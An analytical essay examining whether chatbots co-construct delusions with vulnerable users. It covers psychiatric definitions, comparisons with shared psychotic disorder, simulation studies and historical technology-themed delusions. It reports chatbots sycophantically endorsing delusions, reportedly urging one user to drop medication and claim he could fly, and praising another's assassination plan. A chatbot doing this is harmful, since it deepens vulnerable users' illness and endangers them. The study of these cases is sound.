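# Do AI chatbots co-construct delusions with vulnerable users, and how can we tell?

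## Delusions, chatbots and the three claims to be tested

An AI-associated delusion is a delusion that arises or worsens while someone is using an AI chatbot such as ChatGPT. Reports of such cases multiplied in 2025, and psychiatrists, journalists and courts have been arguing about them since. In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) describe the usual course. A person starts with ordinary, harmless use, but over time the chatbot agrees with their unusual ideas and they become more convinced of them. Some users come to believe that they have uncovered the hidden nature of reality, others that the chatbot is conscious or divine, or that it loves them back.

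A delusion is called "AI-associated" if it occurred alongside chatbot use, whether or not the chatbot contributed to it. To judge whether the chatbot contributed, we need to be clear about what a delusion is and what a chatbot does.

### Psychosis and delusion

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) summarises the definition in the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM-5-TR, which requires at least one of three core symptoms: delusions, hallucinations or disorganised speech. A hallucination is a perception without an outside stimulus, such as a voice in an empty room. Disorganised speech jumps between unconnected ideas and is the outward sign of disorganised thinking. Psychosis occurs in several illnesses, including schizophrenia, severe mania and severe depression.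 It can also occur after taking some drugs, or as a single brief episode. First-episode psychosis is the first time a person becomes psychotic.

A delusion is a belief that stays fixed despite conflicting evidence and that the person's culture or religion does not explain. The fixedness matters most here. Someone who thinks they have founded a new branch of mathematics, but gives up the idea when a mathematician shows them the error, was mistaken and perhaps carried away, but not deluded. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) points out that most reported cases include no structured psychiatric assessment, so readers often cannot tell whether a case is a new psychotic episode, a flare-up of an undiagnosed illness, or a strange belief that falls short of a delusion.

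Delusions also vary in degree, by conviction (how sure the person is), preoccupation (how much of the day the belief takes up) and distress (how much it upsets them). For example, a man may have believed for ten years that a former employer watches him, yet think of it only once a week and still go to work. If he starts thinking of nothing else, his delusion has become much worse, although its content hasn't changed. So a chatbot could do harm without planting a new idea, and searching the chat log for the start of the delusion would miss that harm. Distress can even fall while conviction rises. Many of the reported delusions are grandiose, and a user who believes they have discovered the secret of the universe may feel better while becoming ill enough to need hospital care.

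### How a chatbot produces a reply

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. When a user sends a message, the software first assembles one long text, called the context. According to *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026), the context contains the new message, the conversation so far, standing instructions known as the system prompt and, in many products, saved information about the user. The model then computes how likely each possible next word or word fragment is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. The finished reply becomes part of the context for the next turn.

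If a user writes at the third turn that a neighbour is sending coded signals, and the chatbot agrees at the fourth, both statements are still in the context at the fiftieth turn, unless the conversation has outgrown the length that the model can handle. The chatbot then generates its next answer partly from its own earlier agreement. Nothing in the procedure requires a check against the outside world. The software may run a web search or a calculation and add the results to the context, but the chatbot can also write "I have verified this" without having verified anything.

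Memory across conversations extends the same process by adding notes from earlier chats to the context of a new one, so a belief can carry over between conversations. Without memory, a new chat starts from the system prompt alone, and a theory from an earlier chat is absent unless the user brings it up.

How a model tends to respond to its context depends on its training. Dohnány and colleagues define sycophancy as a tendency to agree with users' views and validate them, probably a by-product of training on ratings from people who prefer agreeable answers. The term describes a pattern in the output, so a chatbot can be sycophantic without any wish to please. It will praise a sound business plan as readily as a delusion.

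### From an editorial to a clinical literature

In August 2023, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard published an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* asking whether chatbots might generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. As Dolan (2025) recounts in *ChatGPT psychosis?*, he argued that a chatbot seems alive even though the user knows it is a machine, and that this conflict might feed psychosis in a predisposed person, especially if the chatbot confirms far-fetched ideas. Østergaard had no verified cases yet, so he used hypothetical examples. In one, a user was convinced that a foreign intelligence agency was spying through the chatbot, and in another, a user had worked out a plan with ChatGPT to save the planet.

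In 2025 the press reported cases that resembled the invented ones. *The New York Times* described Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant who spent up to 16 hours a day with ChatGPT after asking it about the theory that reality is a simulation. Its messages alledgedly called him one of the "Breakers", souls placed in false systems to wake them from within, encouraged him to give up his medication, and assured him that he could fly if he believed it completely. *Rolling Stone* described partners and spouses who believed the chatbot was a divine mentor. Dolan reports that monthly views of Østergaard's editorial rose from about 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June 2025, around the time when critics accused an updated ChatGPT model of excessive flattery. Those figures measure attention rather than how many people fell ill.

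Østergaard returned to the subject that summer in an editorial, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions: From Guesswork to Emerging Cases* (Østergaard, 2025), which asks for clinical case reports, interviews with patients and experiments. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, he says that he is quite certain of a causal link, but adds that "my personal opinion is quite uninteresting" until someone has tested it. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association took a similar view of the evidence in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), saying there were "a lot of anecdotal stories" and little else.

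The first clinical case report, *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), appeared at the end of 2025. It was followed in 2026 by a synthesis of 20 press cases in *The Lancet Psychiatry*, analyses of real chat logs, and searches of hospital records in Denmark and Tennessee. Aarhus University's *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness* describes the Danish search. In Tennessee, clinicians found AI psychosis rare overall and most common in first-episode patients, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Descriptions of cases have improved a great deal since 2023, but Augustin and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that no reported case had established causation.

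### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

The press settled early on the name "AI psychosis", but many psychiatrists dislike it, partly because of the symptoms in reported cases. The psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and colleagues at King's College London examined 17 press cases. Morrin told Scientific American, in *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, that these showed clear signs of delusions but not the hallucinations or disordered thinking that would suggest schizophrenia. Au Yeung and colleagues, including Morrin, later compared a wider set of reports with the diagnostic manuals and found much the same. Hallucinations were rare, and often involved hearing a "voice" or an intention in text on a screen. Users withdrew from other people while engaging intensely with the chatbot. They willingly let it make decisions for them, whereas people with classic delusions of control feel that an outside force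 is imposing on them.

This objection is weaker than it looks, because delusions alone are enough for psychosis under the DSM-5-TR formula, so a person without hallucinations may still be psychotic. Journalists also do not conduct psychiatric examinations, and a symptom missing from a newspaper report may still have been present. But the pattern does show that the label makes people think of the wrong illness.

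The complaint about cause is harder to answer. "AI psychosis", and still more "AI-induced psychosis", implies that AI caused the psychosis. Au Yeung and colleagues note that the chatbot may instead be the content of a delusion with other causes. They also find the label too broad, because people apply it to mania without psychotic symptoms, to emotional dependence on a chatbot and, as internet slang, to plain software errors. They call the clinical phenomenon "AI-associated psychosis", while others prefer "AI-associated delusions". Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, still use "AI psychosis" for both induced and associated cases, and Hudon and Stip keep it as a description but deny that it names a diagnosis.

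Matthew Flathers, Spencer Roux and John Torous replaced the single label with four roles that a chatbot can play, in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. Torous, a psychiatrist who treats psychosis, explains the roles in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026). The chatbot is a catalyst when it triggers psychotic symptoms in someone with no history of them, and an amplifier when it worsens symptoms in someone with a documented history. It is a co-author when it encourages risky action through a story that develops over time. Torous's example is the British teenager who broke into Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen, after a chatbot had reinforced his statement that he was an assassin. The chatbot is an object when the delusion is about the chatbot itself, for instance when a user believes it is sentient.

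The typology is useful, but a single case can involve more than one of its four roles. Catalyst and amplifier are both claims about cause, distinguished by the patient's psychiatric history. Co-author describes what happened in the conversation, and object describes the theme of the belief. A chatbot can be the object of a delusion, co-author of its plot and amplifier of the illness in the same week, or it can be only the object. Torous imagines a person developing schizophrenia who starts to believe a chatbot has supernatural powers. He says the person would probably go on to develop schizophrenia even if the chatbot were taken away.

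Torous thinks that the catalyst role is very rare, partly because the wave of patients he expected never reached his clinic. He specializes in psychosis, so this is some evidence, but it is weaker than it might seem. Few patients arrive saying that a chatbot made them ill, and clinicians who don't ask about chatbot use won't hear about these cases.

Researchers disagree about the name and also about whether the phenomenon is a distinct clinical entity, a disorder that deserves its own diagnosis. Au Yeung and colleagues set out both sides. A diagnosis would prompt doctors to ask about chatbots, much as the recognition of gaming disorder in 2018 drew attention to problem gaming. It would also give researchers common criteria for counting cases and let regulators log them, as they log the side effects of medicines. The cases also look different from established disorders, because the technology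 helps elaborate the delusion. On the other side, psychiatrists already record stressors that bring on an episode, and they can include chatbot use among them. Existing diagnoses such as acute and transient psychotic disorder fit some of the patients. The known cases are the dramatic ones, and nobody knows how many heavy users come to no harm. A well-known label can also change the people it describes, because they may learn about it from the news or a chatbot and come to understand their experience through it.

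Au Yeung and colleagues leave the matter open, but the commentary *AI psychosis is not a new threat* calls the phenomenon "a contemporary presentation of familiar psychopathology", while granting that interactive chatbots make collusion with a delusion easier. For now the sceptics have the better case, since no one has shown that the reported pattern is specific or stable enough to support diagnostic criteria. But we can infer very little about cause from that. Severe sleep loss can help bring on a psychotic episode, although no manual lists a sleep-loss psychosis, and a chatbot could likewise contribute to illness without there being a separate diagnosis for it.

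### Co-construction and the three claims

Augustin and colleagues define AI-associated delusions as false beliefs "actively co-constructed and elaborated" through sustained interaction with AI. Because this definition assumes that the chatbot contributed, anyone judging a case is safer using the term more loosely, for a delusion that arises or worsens during chatbot use. Co-construction then has to be shown. It means that the chatbot adds content or confidence to a delusion, that the user takes up the addition, and that the belief would otherwise have been weaker or different. A chat log can establish what the chatbot added and sometimes, if the user repeats the new idea or acts on it, that the user took it up. It cannot show what the user would have believed without the chatbot.

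Much of the public argument conflates three claims. The output claim is that chatbots endorse and elaborate users' delusions. The belief claim is that chatbots' responses change what users believe or how firmly they believe it. The illness claim is that chatbot use causes episodes of psychosis that would not otherwise have occurred, or makes episodes worse.

One of these claims can be true when another is false, as in this invented case. A woman has been certain for a month that a neighbour is signalling to her through the flickering street lamp outside her flat. She describes the flicker to a chatbot, which replies that the intervals are too regular for a fault and probably carry a message. The output claim is true of this conversation. But if the reply changes neither what she believes nor how certain she is, the belief claim is false.

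In a version of this case with one detail changed, she was half inclined to report a broken lamp to the council before the chatbot replied. After the reply, she is sure the lamp is sending a code and stays up writing it down. The belief claim is true. But she may already have been in a manic episode when she opened the chatbot, one that would have put her in hospital on the same day without it, just as ill but with a different delusion. In that case the illness claim is false.

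The illness claim can also be true when the output claim is false. Torous describes a patient who is managing a diagnosed illness well until an invented romance with a chatbot keeps them up all night and away from other people. Even if that chatbot never endorsed a delusion, the lost sleep could bring on a relapse, and that harm would not be co-construction.

### What would have happened otherwise

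The belief claim and the illness claim both compare what happened with a counterfactual, which nobody observed. The counterfactual is what the same person would have believed, or how ill they would have become, if the chatbot had behaved differently or had not been there. It needs to be specific, because a man without ChatGPT might have talked to his sister, or he might have found an online forum full of people who shared his suspicions. A court considering a product's design may care less about what would have happened without chatbots than about what would have happened if the same chatbot had disagreed.

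No one can observe what would have happened without the chatbot, so people infer it from patterns, and two kinds of error are common. The first comes from confounders, which are third factors that raise both chatbot use and the risk of psychosis, so that the two occur together even if neither affects the other. Stimulant drugs are an obvious candidate, because they keep people awake and talkative and can cause psychosis by themselves. Age is a less obvious one. According to *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, the early stage of many schizophrenia-spectrum disorders falls in adolescence and early adulthood, when people also use generative AI most. Some young people would therefore become psychotic during a period of heavy chatbot use even if chatbots were harmless.

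Sleep loss is harder to classify because it can be a cause or a result of chatbot use. If insomnia came first and left the person awake with a phone, it is a confounder. If the chatbot kept the person awake, it did harm through the lost sleep, and an analysis that adjusts for sleep will hide part of the effect. Torous observes that people in the reported cases often stay up all night and isolate themselves. Researchers have to establish in each case whether the chatbot use or the sleeplessness came first.

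The other error is to overlook reverse causation, in which early illness drives the heavy chatbot use. In the weeks or months before a first episode, people often withdraw, sleep badly and become absorbed in new ideas, which they can discuss with a chatbot at any hour. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites emerging evidence that people at raised risk of psychosis are more prone to problematic use of digital media in general. Heavy use before a diagnosis therefore doesn't show that the chatbot caused the illness, because the illness also began before the diagnosis. But even when someone turns to a chatbot because they are already becoming ill, its replies may make them worse.

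## Comparing the cases with shared psychotic disorder

Long before chatbots, psychiatrists had to judge whether one person in a close relationship had made the other delusional. In shared psychotic disorder, a delusion passes from one person (the primary) to another (the secondary), usually a spouse or close relative. Some researchers now apply the disorder's older French name, folie à deux ("madness of two"), to chatbot users. Doctors traditionally expected the secondary to recover once the pair lived apart, so if a chatbot user is in the secondary's position, taking away the chatbot should help. But the evidence from human pairs is more limited than that expectation suggests.

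### The classical disorder and its subtypes

The French psychiatrists Charles Lasègue and Jules Falret coined the term "folie à deux" in 1877 to describe a delusion that spreads from an active patient to a receptive companion. Costa Pereira (2006), in *A loucura como fenômeno transindividual*, quotes their conditions for this to happen. The companion had to be unintelligent and docile, live in constant contact with the patient, and have a personal stake in the belief, because they thought people give in to another's madness only when it seems to fulfil a cherished wish. *Folie a Deux*, a case report from a medical ward, adds that the pair had to live without outside influence and that the delusion had to be somewhat plausible. Lasègue and Falret thought that only the patient was truly psychotic and that the companion was merely "absurdly credulous" (quoted in *Crime and Folie À Deux*, 2018).

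Other psychiatrists soon described pairs that did not fit Lasègue and Falret's description. In the early 1940s, Alexander Gralnick reviewed 103 cases and sorted them into four subtypes, which StatPearls, an online medical reference work, describes. In imposed psychosis, the form Lasègue and Falret had described, a psychotic person passes a delusion to a healthy person, who drops it soon after they separate. In communicated psychosis, the second person resists for a long time before accepting the delusion, and keeps it even after separation. In simultaneous psychosis, both people become psychotic together, after long contact and sometimes with shared genetic risks. In induced psychosis, someone who is already psychotic takes on new delusions from another patient.

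These definitions make the disorder as a whole hard to test, because no result of separating a pair could count against it. A case counts as imposed if the secondary's delusion fades after separation and as communicated if it persists. Anyone who compares a chatbot user with a secondary therefore has to choose the subtype beforehand, or the comparison predicts nothing about what happens when the user stops using the chatbot.

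### What the case reviews found

Two later reviews quantified the classical picture. Silveira and Seeman (1995), in *Shared psychotic disorder*, analysed case reports published from 1942 to 1993. Arnone, Patel and Tan (2006), in *The nosological significance of Folie à Deux*, extended the review to 2005. They found 64 further cases, kept the 42 that met their criteria, and compared them with the 61 from the earlier review.

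Nearly all the pairs were close relatives or couples. Silveira and Seeman found that married couples, siblings, and parents with children made up 90.2% of pairs, in roughly equal parts. Of the 42 later pairs, 22 were married or common-law couples, 11 were siblings, eight were a parent and child, and one was a pair of friends. The diagnosis requires a close relationship, so this is partly true by definition. Two sisters may both become ill because they inherited the same risk, but shared genes usually can't explain why a husband and wife hold the same delusion.

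Isolation was common too, though its frequency is uncertain. Silveira and Seeman classed 67.3% of their pairs as socially isolated. Arnone and colleagues cite that review's figure as 84% and report 64.3% for their own cases. All these figures depend on what the doctor writing up each case chose to record.

There is much less evidence that the primary dominates the secondary. Arnone and colleagues found only five secondaries whom the case reports described as passive. The secondaries were 46 years old on average and the primaries 53, but the difference was not statistically significant. About two-thirds of each group were women. According to StatPearls, some authors describe partners who exchange roles.

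Many secondaries had illnesses of their own. In the later cases, 12 of 42 had another diagnosis: six had schizophrenia, three depression, two bipolar disorder and one cognitive impairment. Arnone and colleagues give a far higher share, 89%, for the earlier cases, but they also count 54 of the same 61 secondaries as having "pure" shared delusional disorder, which contradicts that figure. Arnone and colleagues suggest that contact with the primary may determine only when a susceptible person falls ill.

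The numbers don't support that strong a claim. Dementia and intellectual disability, which were common in the earlier cases, can make someone easy to persuade without making them likely to become psychotic on their own. The six secondaries with schizophrenia fit the argument better. Neither review had a comparison group of people who lived with a deluded relative and stayed well, so nobody can say how much prior illness raised the risk.

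The reviews contain almost nothing on recovery after separation. Arnone and colleagues list treatments only for the later cases and give no recovery rates. Eight secondaries had separation alone, 13 had separation with medication, and 26 are listed under medication alone, but these categories must overlap because they add up to more than 42. Individual reports vary. *Folie a famille* (Srivastava and Borkar, 2010) describes a family of five who shared one member's delusions of persecution, and temporary separation made the others' delusions less intense. *Folie à deux* (Kumar, Subramanyam and colleagues, 2005) states that most patients need several treatments, including medication and psychotherapy, as well as separation.

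### Why the diagnosis disappeared

The American diagnostic manual, the DSM, listed the condition as shared paranoid disorder in its third edition and as shared psychotic disorder in its fourth. DSM-5 dropped the separate diagnosis in 2013. Someone who takes on another person's delusion and meets the criteria for delusional disorder now receives that diagnosis, and doctors record the remaining cases under "other specified" psychotic disorders. Similarly, the World Health Organization's ICD-10 had a separate category for induced delusional disorder, but ICD-11 places such cases within delusional disorder.

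Both manuals now classify the secondary mainly by symptoms, and the evidence for a separate illness was never strong. *Folie à Deux and the Courts* (2010), a review of American case law, calls the diagnosis poorly validated and hard to study under controlled conditions. Most of what doctors know about it comes from case reports and anecdotes, including one about an elderly woman's dog whose behaviour had adapted to her delusions. One person may still influence another's delusion, but resemblance to such a poorly established disorder does not make a chatbot case more scientifically credible.

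### The chatbot as the other half of the pair

Dohnány and colleagues use folie à deux as an image for a feedback loop they call bidirectional belief amplification, so their argument does not depend on the old diagnosis being sound. A user voices a suspicion, and the chatbot validates it. The user takes the reply as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider and states the suspicion more firmly. The chatbot's next reply builds on that firmer statement, and the cycle repeats. Neither side needs to start with a delusion, whereas in imposed psychosis one person passes a fully formed delusion to the other.

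To see whether such a loop could occur, they had two copies of GPT-4o-mini talk to each other. One played a user with a set level of paranoia, and the other played a chatbot with one of six personas, ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Every conversation began with the user saying that colleagues had not invited them to lunch and asking whether this was deliberate. After ten turns, another copy rated each message for paranoia from 1 to 10.

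Across 300 conversations, the more paranoid a message was, the more paranoid the other side's next message tended to be. The coefficient was 0.374 from chatbot to user and 0.450 from user to chatbot. Both were statistically significant with controls for the pairing of personas, the point in the conversation and each speaker's earlier paranoia.

This shows that the loop can occur in text, but it is weak evidence about people, as Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge. A language model continues the tone of its input, so the simulated user was bound to be impressionable. A real person might tire of the subject by the fourth reply, or ask a colleague about the lunch. The researchers had also told some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, reasoning that long conversations might produce similar behaviour. They call many aspects of their proposal speculative and do not know how common the loop is.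 Two of them treat patients in British mental health clinics and report similar dynamics in people with emerging psychosis and mania, but they give no details that would let a reader judge the cause.

### Osler's alternative

In *Hallucinating with AI*, the philosopher Lucy Osler (2025) starts from a different theory, distributed cognition, which holds that some thinking takes place across a person and their tools. In the best-known example, from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, a man named Otto has Alzheimer's disease and looks up a museum's address in his notebook instead of remembering it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of his memory. On Osler's account, a tool becomes more a part of someone's thinking the more they rely on it, trust it and adapt it to themselves. If Otto used a chatbot in the same way, and it listed an invented museum among his favourites,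 the mistake would become part of how he remembers New York.

A delusion can be spread across a person and a tool in the same way. Osler's main case is Jaswant Singh Chail, the Windsor Castle intruder whom Torous also cites. He had told Sarai, his companion on the chatbot app Replika, that he was an assassin of the Sith, the villains of the Star Wars films. Sarai replied that his plan was wise, that he was well trained and that it loved him. Osler suggests that in an earlier period he might have worked out the plan in a journal, which would not have replied. Osler describes the chatbot as both a tool and a "quasi-Other", which a user can experience as a partner who confirms what is real, even while knowing that it is not a person.

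This account avoids two difficulties in the comparison with folie à deux. It requires only one believer, so nobody has to decide which party is the primary or whether the chatbot believes anything. It also explains how a chatbot can support a delusion without introducing a false claim. In Osler's example, a user asks how to recover a fortune that his mother is hiding in a Swiss vault, and the chatbot accepts the story and suggests talking to her or hiring a lawyer.

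The idea of a distributed delusion is less useful, though, as an account of cause. Chail's delusion would have been distributed across him and his journal too, so the description can be true whether or not the tool strengthened the belief. Showing that the chatbot contributed would require evidence that its replies did something a journal could not. Osler also uses "delusion" broadly, for many beliefs that are detached from reality, so a distributed delusion in this sense need not involve illness.

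Osler does offer one testable speculation, which is that a chatbot's affirmation can make a private belief feel shared, and so easier to act on. Psychiatrists have long observed that people often don't act on their delusions. Eugen Bleuler, who introduced the term schizophrenia, remarked that none of the patients who believed they were generals had tried to behave like one. Chail did act on his delusions, but his case is weak evidence for Osler's idea, since the public knows about him because he acted, and he was also depressed and hearing voices. Researchers could test the idea by comparing people with similar delusions who did and did not discuss them with a chatbot.

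### How far the analogy holds

The table compares human pairs with a user and a chatbot.

| Feature | Human pairs | User and chatbot | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the belief | Usually the primary, who is already deluded | Often the user, though the chatbot may add ideas | Partial |
| Shared belief | Both people hold it, usually with equal intensity | The user holds it; the chatbot writes text that fits it | Poor |
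| Closeness | Nearly always family | Long conversations, sometimes an imagined friendship or romance | Partial |
| Isolation | About two-thirds of pairs or more | A private conversation, even in a full household | Partial |
| Dominance | Expected in theory, seldom recorded | The chatbot sounds expert but readily gives way | Poor |
| Personal stake | The belief promises something the secondary wants | Many delusions are grandiose or romantic | Good |
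| Two-way influence | Secondaries may elaborate the delusion | Each message can shape the next | Plausible |
| Illness in the person influenced | Common | Often unknown, for lack of psychiatric assessment | Unclear |
| Separation | Possible, but often comes with medication | Easy to begin and easy to undo | Partial |

The roles are hardest to assign when the user has the idea first. The classical rule then makes the user the primary and the chatbot the secondary, which takes up the delusion. *Folie à Deux and the Courts* describes a criminal case with two people in these roles. An Illinois man believed that God was sending him messages, and his wife typed them into more than 50 letters, some of which threatened judges. She put his delusion into writing, much as a chatbot might, and three experts diagnosed folie à deux. But a doctor looking for a secondary is looking for a second patient,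 which a chatbot can't be. Only the user can be ill, and the classical account treats the user as the source of the delusion.

Human pairs also show that the person who introduces a delusion need not supply all of its content. *Folie à Deux and the Courts* describes a New York custody case in which a mother came to believe that her children's father had abused them in satanic rituals. The son and then the daughter began to report memories of abuse, which grew more elaborate. Their mother and stepfather discussed the memories with them at length and helped them keep journals. The finding of folie à deux came from a court, not a clinic, but the case still shows how the mother introduced the theme, the children added details, and the adults treated those details as confirmation. Similarly, a chatbot may add a name, a history and a list of enemies to a suspicion that a user brings to it. If the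 user was already psychotic, Gralnick's induced subtype fits better than the imposed one, because it covers a patient who acquires new delusions.

Whether a chatbot can share a belief depends on how strictly "share" is defined. Christopherson and Robertson cite criteria from 1956 that require partners to "accept, support and share" each other's delusional ideas. A chatbot's messages can support an idea, but Dohnány and colleagues use "belief" only as shorthand for a model's capacity to play the role of someone who has one. They also note that chatbots tend to reverse their position too readily when a user objects. A wife who shares her husband's delusion still holds it between conversations, whereas a chatbot that agreed with an idea may call it implausible in a new chat. The dog in the case report presumably had no beliefs about its owner's enemies, yet its behaviour could still have seemed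 to confirm hers. The effect on the user depends on whether the replies look like an independent second opinion.

When two people share a delusion, isolation removes the people who might object. A chatbot user can live with a sceptical family and still spend six hours a night in a conversation where nobody objects. Dohnány and colleagues call this a "single-person echo chamber". They also cite two studies by OpenAI and MIT in which heavy chatbot use was associated with loneliness and emotional dependence, although lonely people may just use chatbots more. Osler points out that someone with an unusual belief once had to make some effort to find a cult or a group of conspiracy theorists to confirm it.

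The dominance seen in shared psychotic disorder has no close equivalent in chatbot use. A cult leader dictates what followers believe, whereas a chatbot user can change the instructions or start again if the answers disappoint. The chatbot may still have authority because it writes fluently and seems to know a great deal. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study in which people's answers to general knowledge questions shifted more with how intelligent they thought a chatbot was than with how conscious they thought it was. This suggests that a chatbot could influence someone who regards it purely as a machine. The user can overrule the chatbot at any time but may still take its agreement as expert confirmation.

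### Predictions

The best-known prediction is that the user will improve after separation from the chatbot, but this depends on the user's role. In imposed psychosis, the secondary recovers after separation and the primary stays ill. A user who was well and took the idea from the chatbot resembles the secondary and should improve, while one who brought a settled delusion to it resembles the primary and should remain deluded. Osler's account instead suggests that, without the chatbot, the delusion might lose detail and momentum while the central conviction survives.

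If the chatbot contributed content, some of it should turn up in the user's belief. A chatbot reportedly told Eugene Torres that he was one of the "Breakers", but this is evidence of uptake only if he later used the idea himself. He should also not have met the idea elsewhere first, since theories of simulated reality are easy to find online. When every part of a delusion appears in the user's messages before the chatbot's, the chatbot can at most have added confidence. Added confidence may matter more than added content, but it is harder to see in a transcript.

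A loop also requires influence in both directions. If the chatbot only mirrors the user, a rise in the user's paranoia will predict more paranoid replies, but not the reverse. Researchers can check this in real chat logs, as Dohnány and colleagues did in simulated ones. Even a two-way pattern would not prove that the chatbot influences the user. A user who is becoming manic will write more extreme messages each night whatever the replies are, and a chatbot that follows along will seem to be leading whenever its message comes before a more extreme one from the user.

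### What separation can prove

The prediction about separation is the one most likely to persuade a doctor or a court, but it rests on the weakest part of the older evidence. *Shared Psychotic Disorder in Old Age* gives the classical expectation that the secondary was mentally sound beforehand and recovers rapidly once the pair are apart. The case reviews support neither claim well. Many secondaries had other illnesses, and many of those who left the primary also received medication, so either the separation or the medication could have caused any recovery.

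The way doctors diagnose shared psychotic disorder may also make separation seem more effective than it is. StatPearls advises doctors to consider an alternative diagnosis if the delusions persist after separation. If doctors follow that advice, patients who stay deluded are no longer counted as cases, and separation will appear to work in those who remain. The same could happen with chatbots if people apply the label "AI-associated" only to users who recovered after logging off.

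A chatbot user who enters hospital often loses access to the chatbot on the same day that antipsychotic medication, regular sleep and daily company begin. Improvement over the following week fits the folie à deux account, but doctors would also hope to see it in a patient whose delusion had nothing to do with a chatbot. A user who stops using the chatbot at home, with no new medication and no change in sleep, would be more informative. Even then, some brief psychotic episodes end on their own, and people may stop using the chatbot because they are already starting to doubt the delusion.

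Prior illness weakens the analogy in a different way. If a user with early schizophrenia would have had a first episode by the summer anyway, and a chatbot's replies helped bring it on in March, the chatbot would have caused an earlier and perhaps more dangerous episode, but not the schizophrenia itself. Arnone and colleagues raise this possibility for human secondaries when they call the primary a "temporal trigger". Their case reports could not show how often this happens, because none could follow the same person through a year without the primary.

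## Ruling out delusions that only borrow their content from technology

The comparison with folie à deux depends on the assumption that a chatbot can influence its user, which a sceptic may reject. For at least two centuries, people who become psychotic have used the newest machines to explain their experiences. A delusion about ChatGPT may therefore be an old illness that has taken a new theme and would have appeared in another form without the chatbot. This is content borrowing, in which technology supplies a delusion's theme but does not help cause it. In *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, Nielsen and Osler (2026) apply an older phrase about schizophrenic delusions, "old wine in new bottles", to many of the supposedly new cases.

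The history strongly supports one part of this account, that the themes of delusions change with technology. It is much weaker evidence that technology never contributes to illness, because the historical studies did not collect the figures that would show whether it does.

### From the air loom to the influencing machine

John Haslam's *Illustrations of madness* (1810) is about one patient, James Tilly Matthews, a merchant whom Bethlem Hospital in London confined in the late 1790s. Matthews believed that a gang was attacking him from a distance with a machine called the air loom. The title page lists "bomb-bursting, lobster-cracking, and lengthening the brain" among the tortures. In *Being a Psycho-Machine*, the psychiatrist Thomas Fuchs shows how closely the machine followed the science of its day. Its levers, valves, batteries and gas cylinders resembled the equipment of mechanised textile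 mills and the new chemistry of gases. It supposedly worked through a magnetic fluid, and Matthews had come across mesmerism, a system of healing based on such a fluid, in Paris. Before the Industrial Revolution, according to Fuchs, patients with similar experiences blamed magic, demons or the devil.

Matthews seems to have been suspicious before his delusions involved a machine. Fuchs notes that Matthews was already accusing England's political enemies of secret "machinations" in a letter of 1796, and that the delusion about machinery developed later. He also worked out the air loom in extraordinary detail without any machine responding to him. An elaborate delusion is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a chatbot elaborated it.

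Later inventions entered delusions quickly. In 1897 the American pathologist Louis Waldstein wrote that the hallucinations of the insane did not yet include the telephone or the phonograph, but might in twenty years. Davies (2023) points out in *Troubled by technology* that asylums in Europe and America had already been dealing with such patients for years.

In *The Origin of the Influencing Machine in Schizophrenia* (1919), the psychoanalyst Victor Tausk describes patients who complained of an apparatus of cranks, wires and batteries that put thoughts into their heads or removed them. They used whatever technical knowledge they had to work out how it was built, and as science became more popular, they drew on every force known to technology. But many patients had the same complaints and described no machine, blaming telepathy or nothing at all. One man, Josef H., felt electrical currents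 running through his body and was proud of producing them himself.

Tausk concluded that patients first notice strange changes in their body or thoughts, then suspect that someone is causing them, and only then decide that the person is using a machine. His main case, a former philosophy student he calls Natalija A., fits the later steps. She believed that a professor she had rejected was controlling her through an electrical machine made in Berlin and shaped like her own body. She said he had turned to it only after failing to influence her by suggestion.

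If Tausk was right about the order of events, the technology appears too late to have caused the illness. But he never followed one patient through the whole sequence. He pieced it together from different patients, and compared this to reconstructing a parasite's life cycle from separate blood cells. He also interpreted the machine as a symbol of the patient's genitals. A reader can reject that interpretation and still accept the order of events, which a doctor can check in a patient.

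### A century of hospital records

Case histories show that delusions can borrow their content from technology, but not how often they do, so researchers have turned to old hospital records. In *Psychopathology of Schizophrenia in Ljubljana (Slovenia) From 1881 To 2000*, Škodlar, Dernovšek and Kocmur (2008) randomly sampled 120 records of first admissions for schizophrenia. Delusions with technical themes, and delusions of outside influence and control, became more common after radio spread through Slovenia in the 1920s and television in the 1950s. Delusions of persecution and self-reference increased after 1941, which the researchers connect with the change of political regime.

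Part of this pattern may come from changes in what doctors asked and recorded. The researchers also found a striking increase in "first-rank symptoms" after the 1950s, when the ideas of the German psychiatrist Kurt Schneider became popular. Schneider had listed symptoms he thought typical of schizophrenia, including the experience of outside control over one's thoughts or movements. Doctors who had learned the list would have asked about control more often and written down more of what they heard. Some of the apparent effect of television on delusions of control could therefore be due to Schneider's influence on doctors.

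Cannon and Kramer (2012), in *Delusion content across the 20th century in an American psychiatric hospital*, did something similar with the records of 102 patients at one state hospital. Persecution was the most common theme throughout, and it became more frequent after 1950, as did the belief that one was being spied on. The researchers connect the spying delusions with both new technology and the Cold War, but the records don't show how much each contributed. A recent review by Bokhari, Osman and colleagues (2026), *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age*, describes this study as showing a rise in technology-themed delusions, which is more than its results support. Apart from general persecution and spying, Cannon and Kramer found no difference in content between the two halves of the century, and they had complete data for only 15 patients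 from before 1940.

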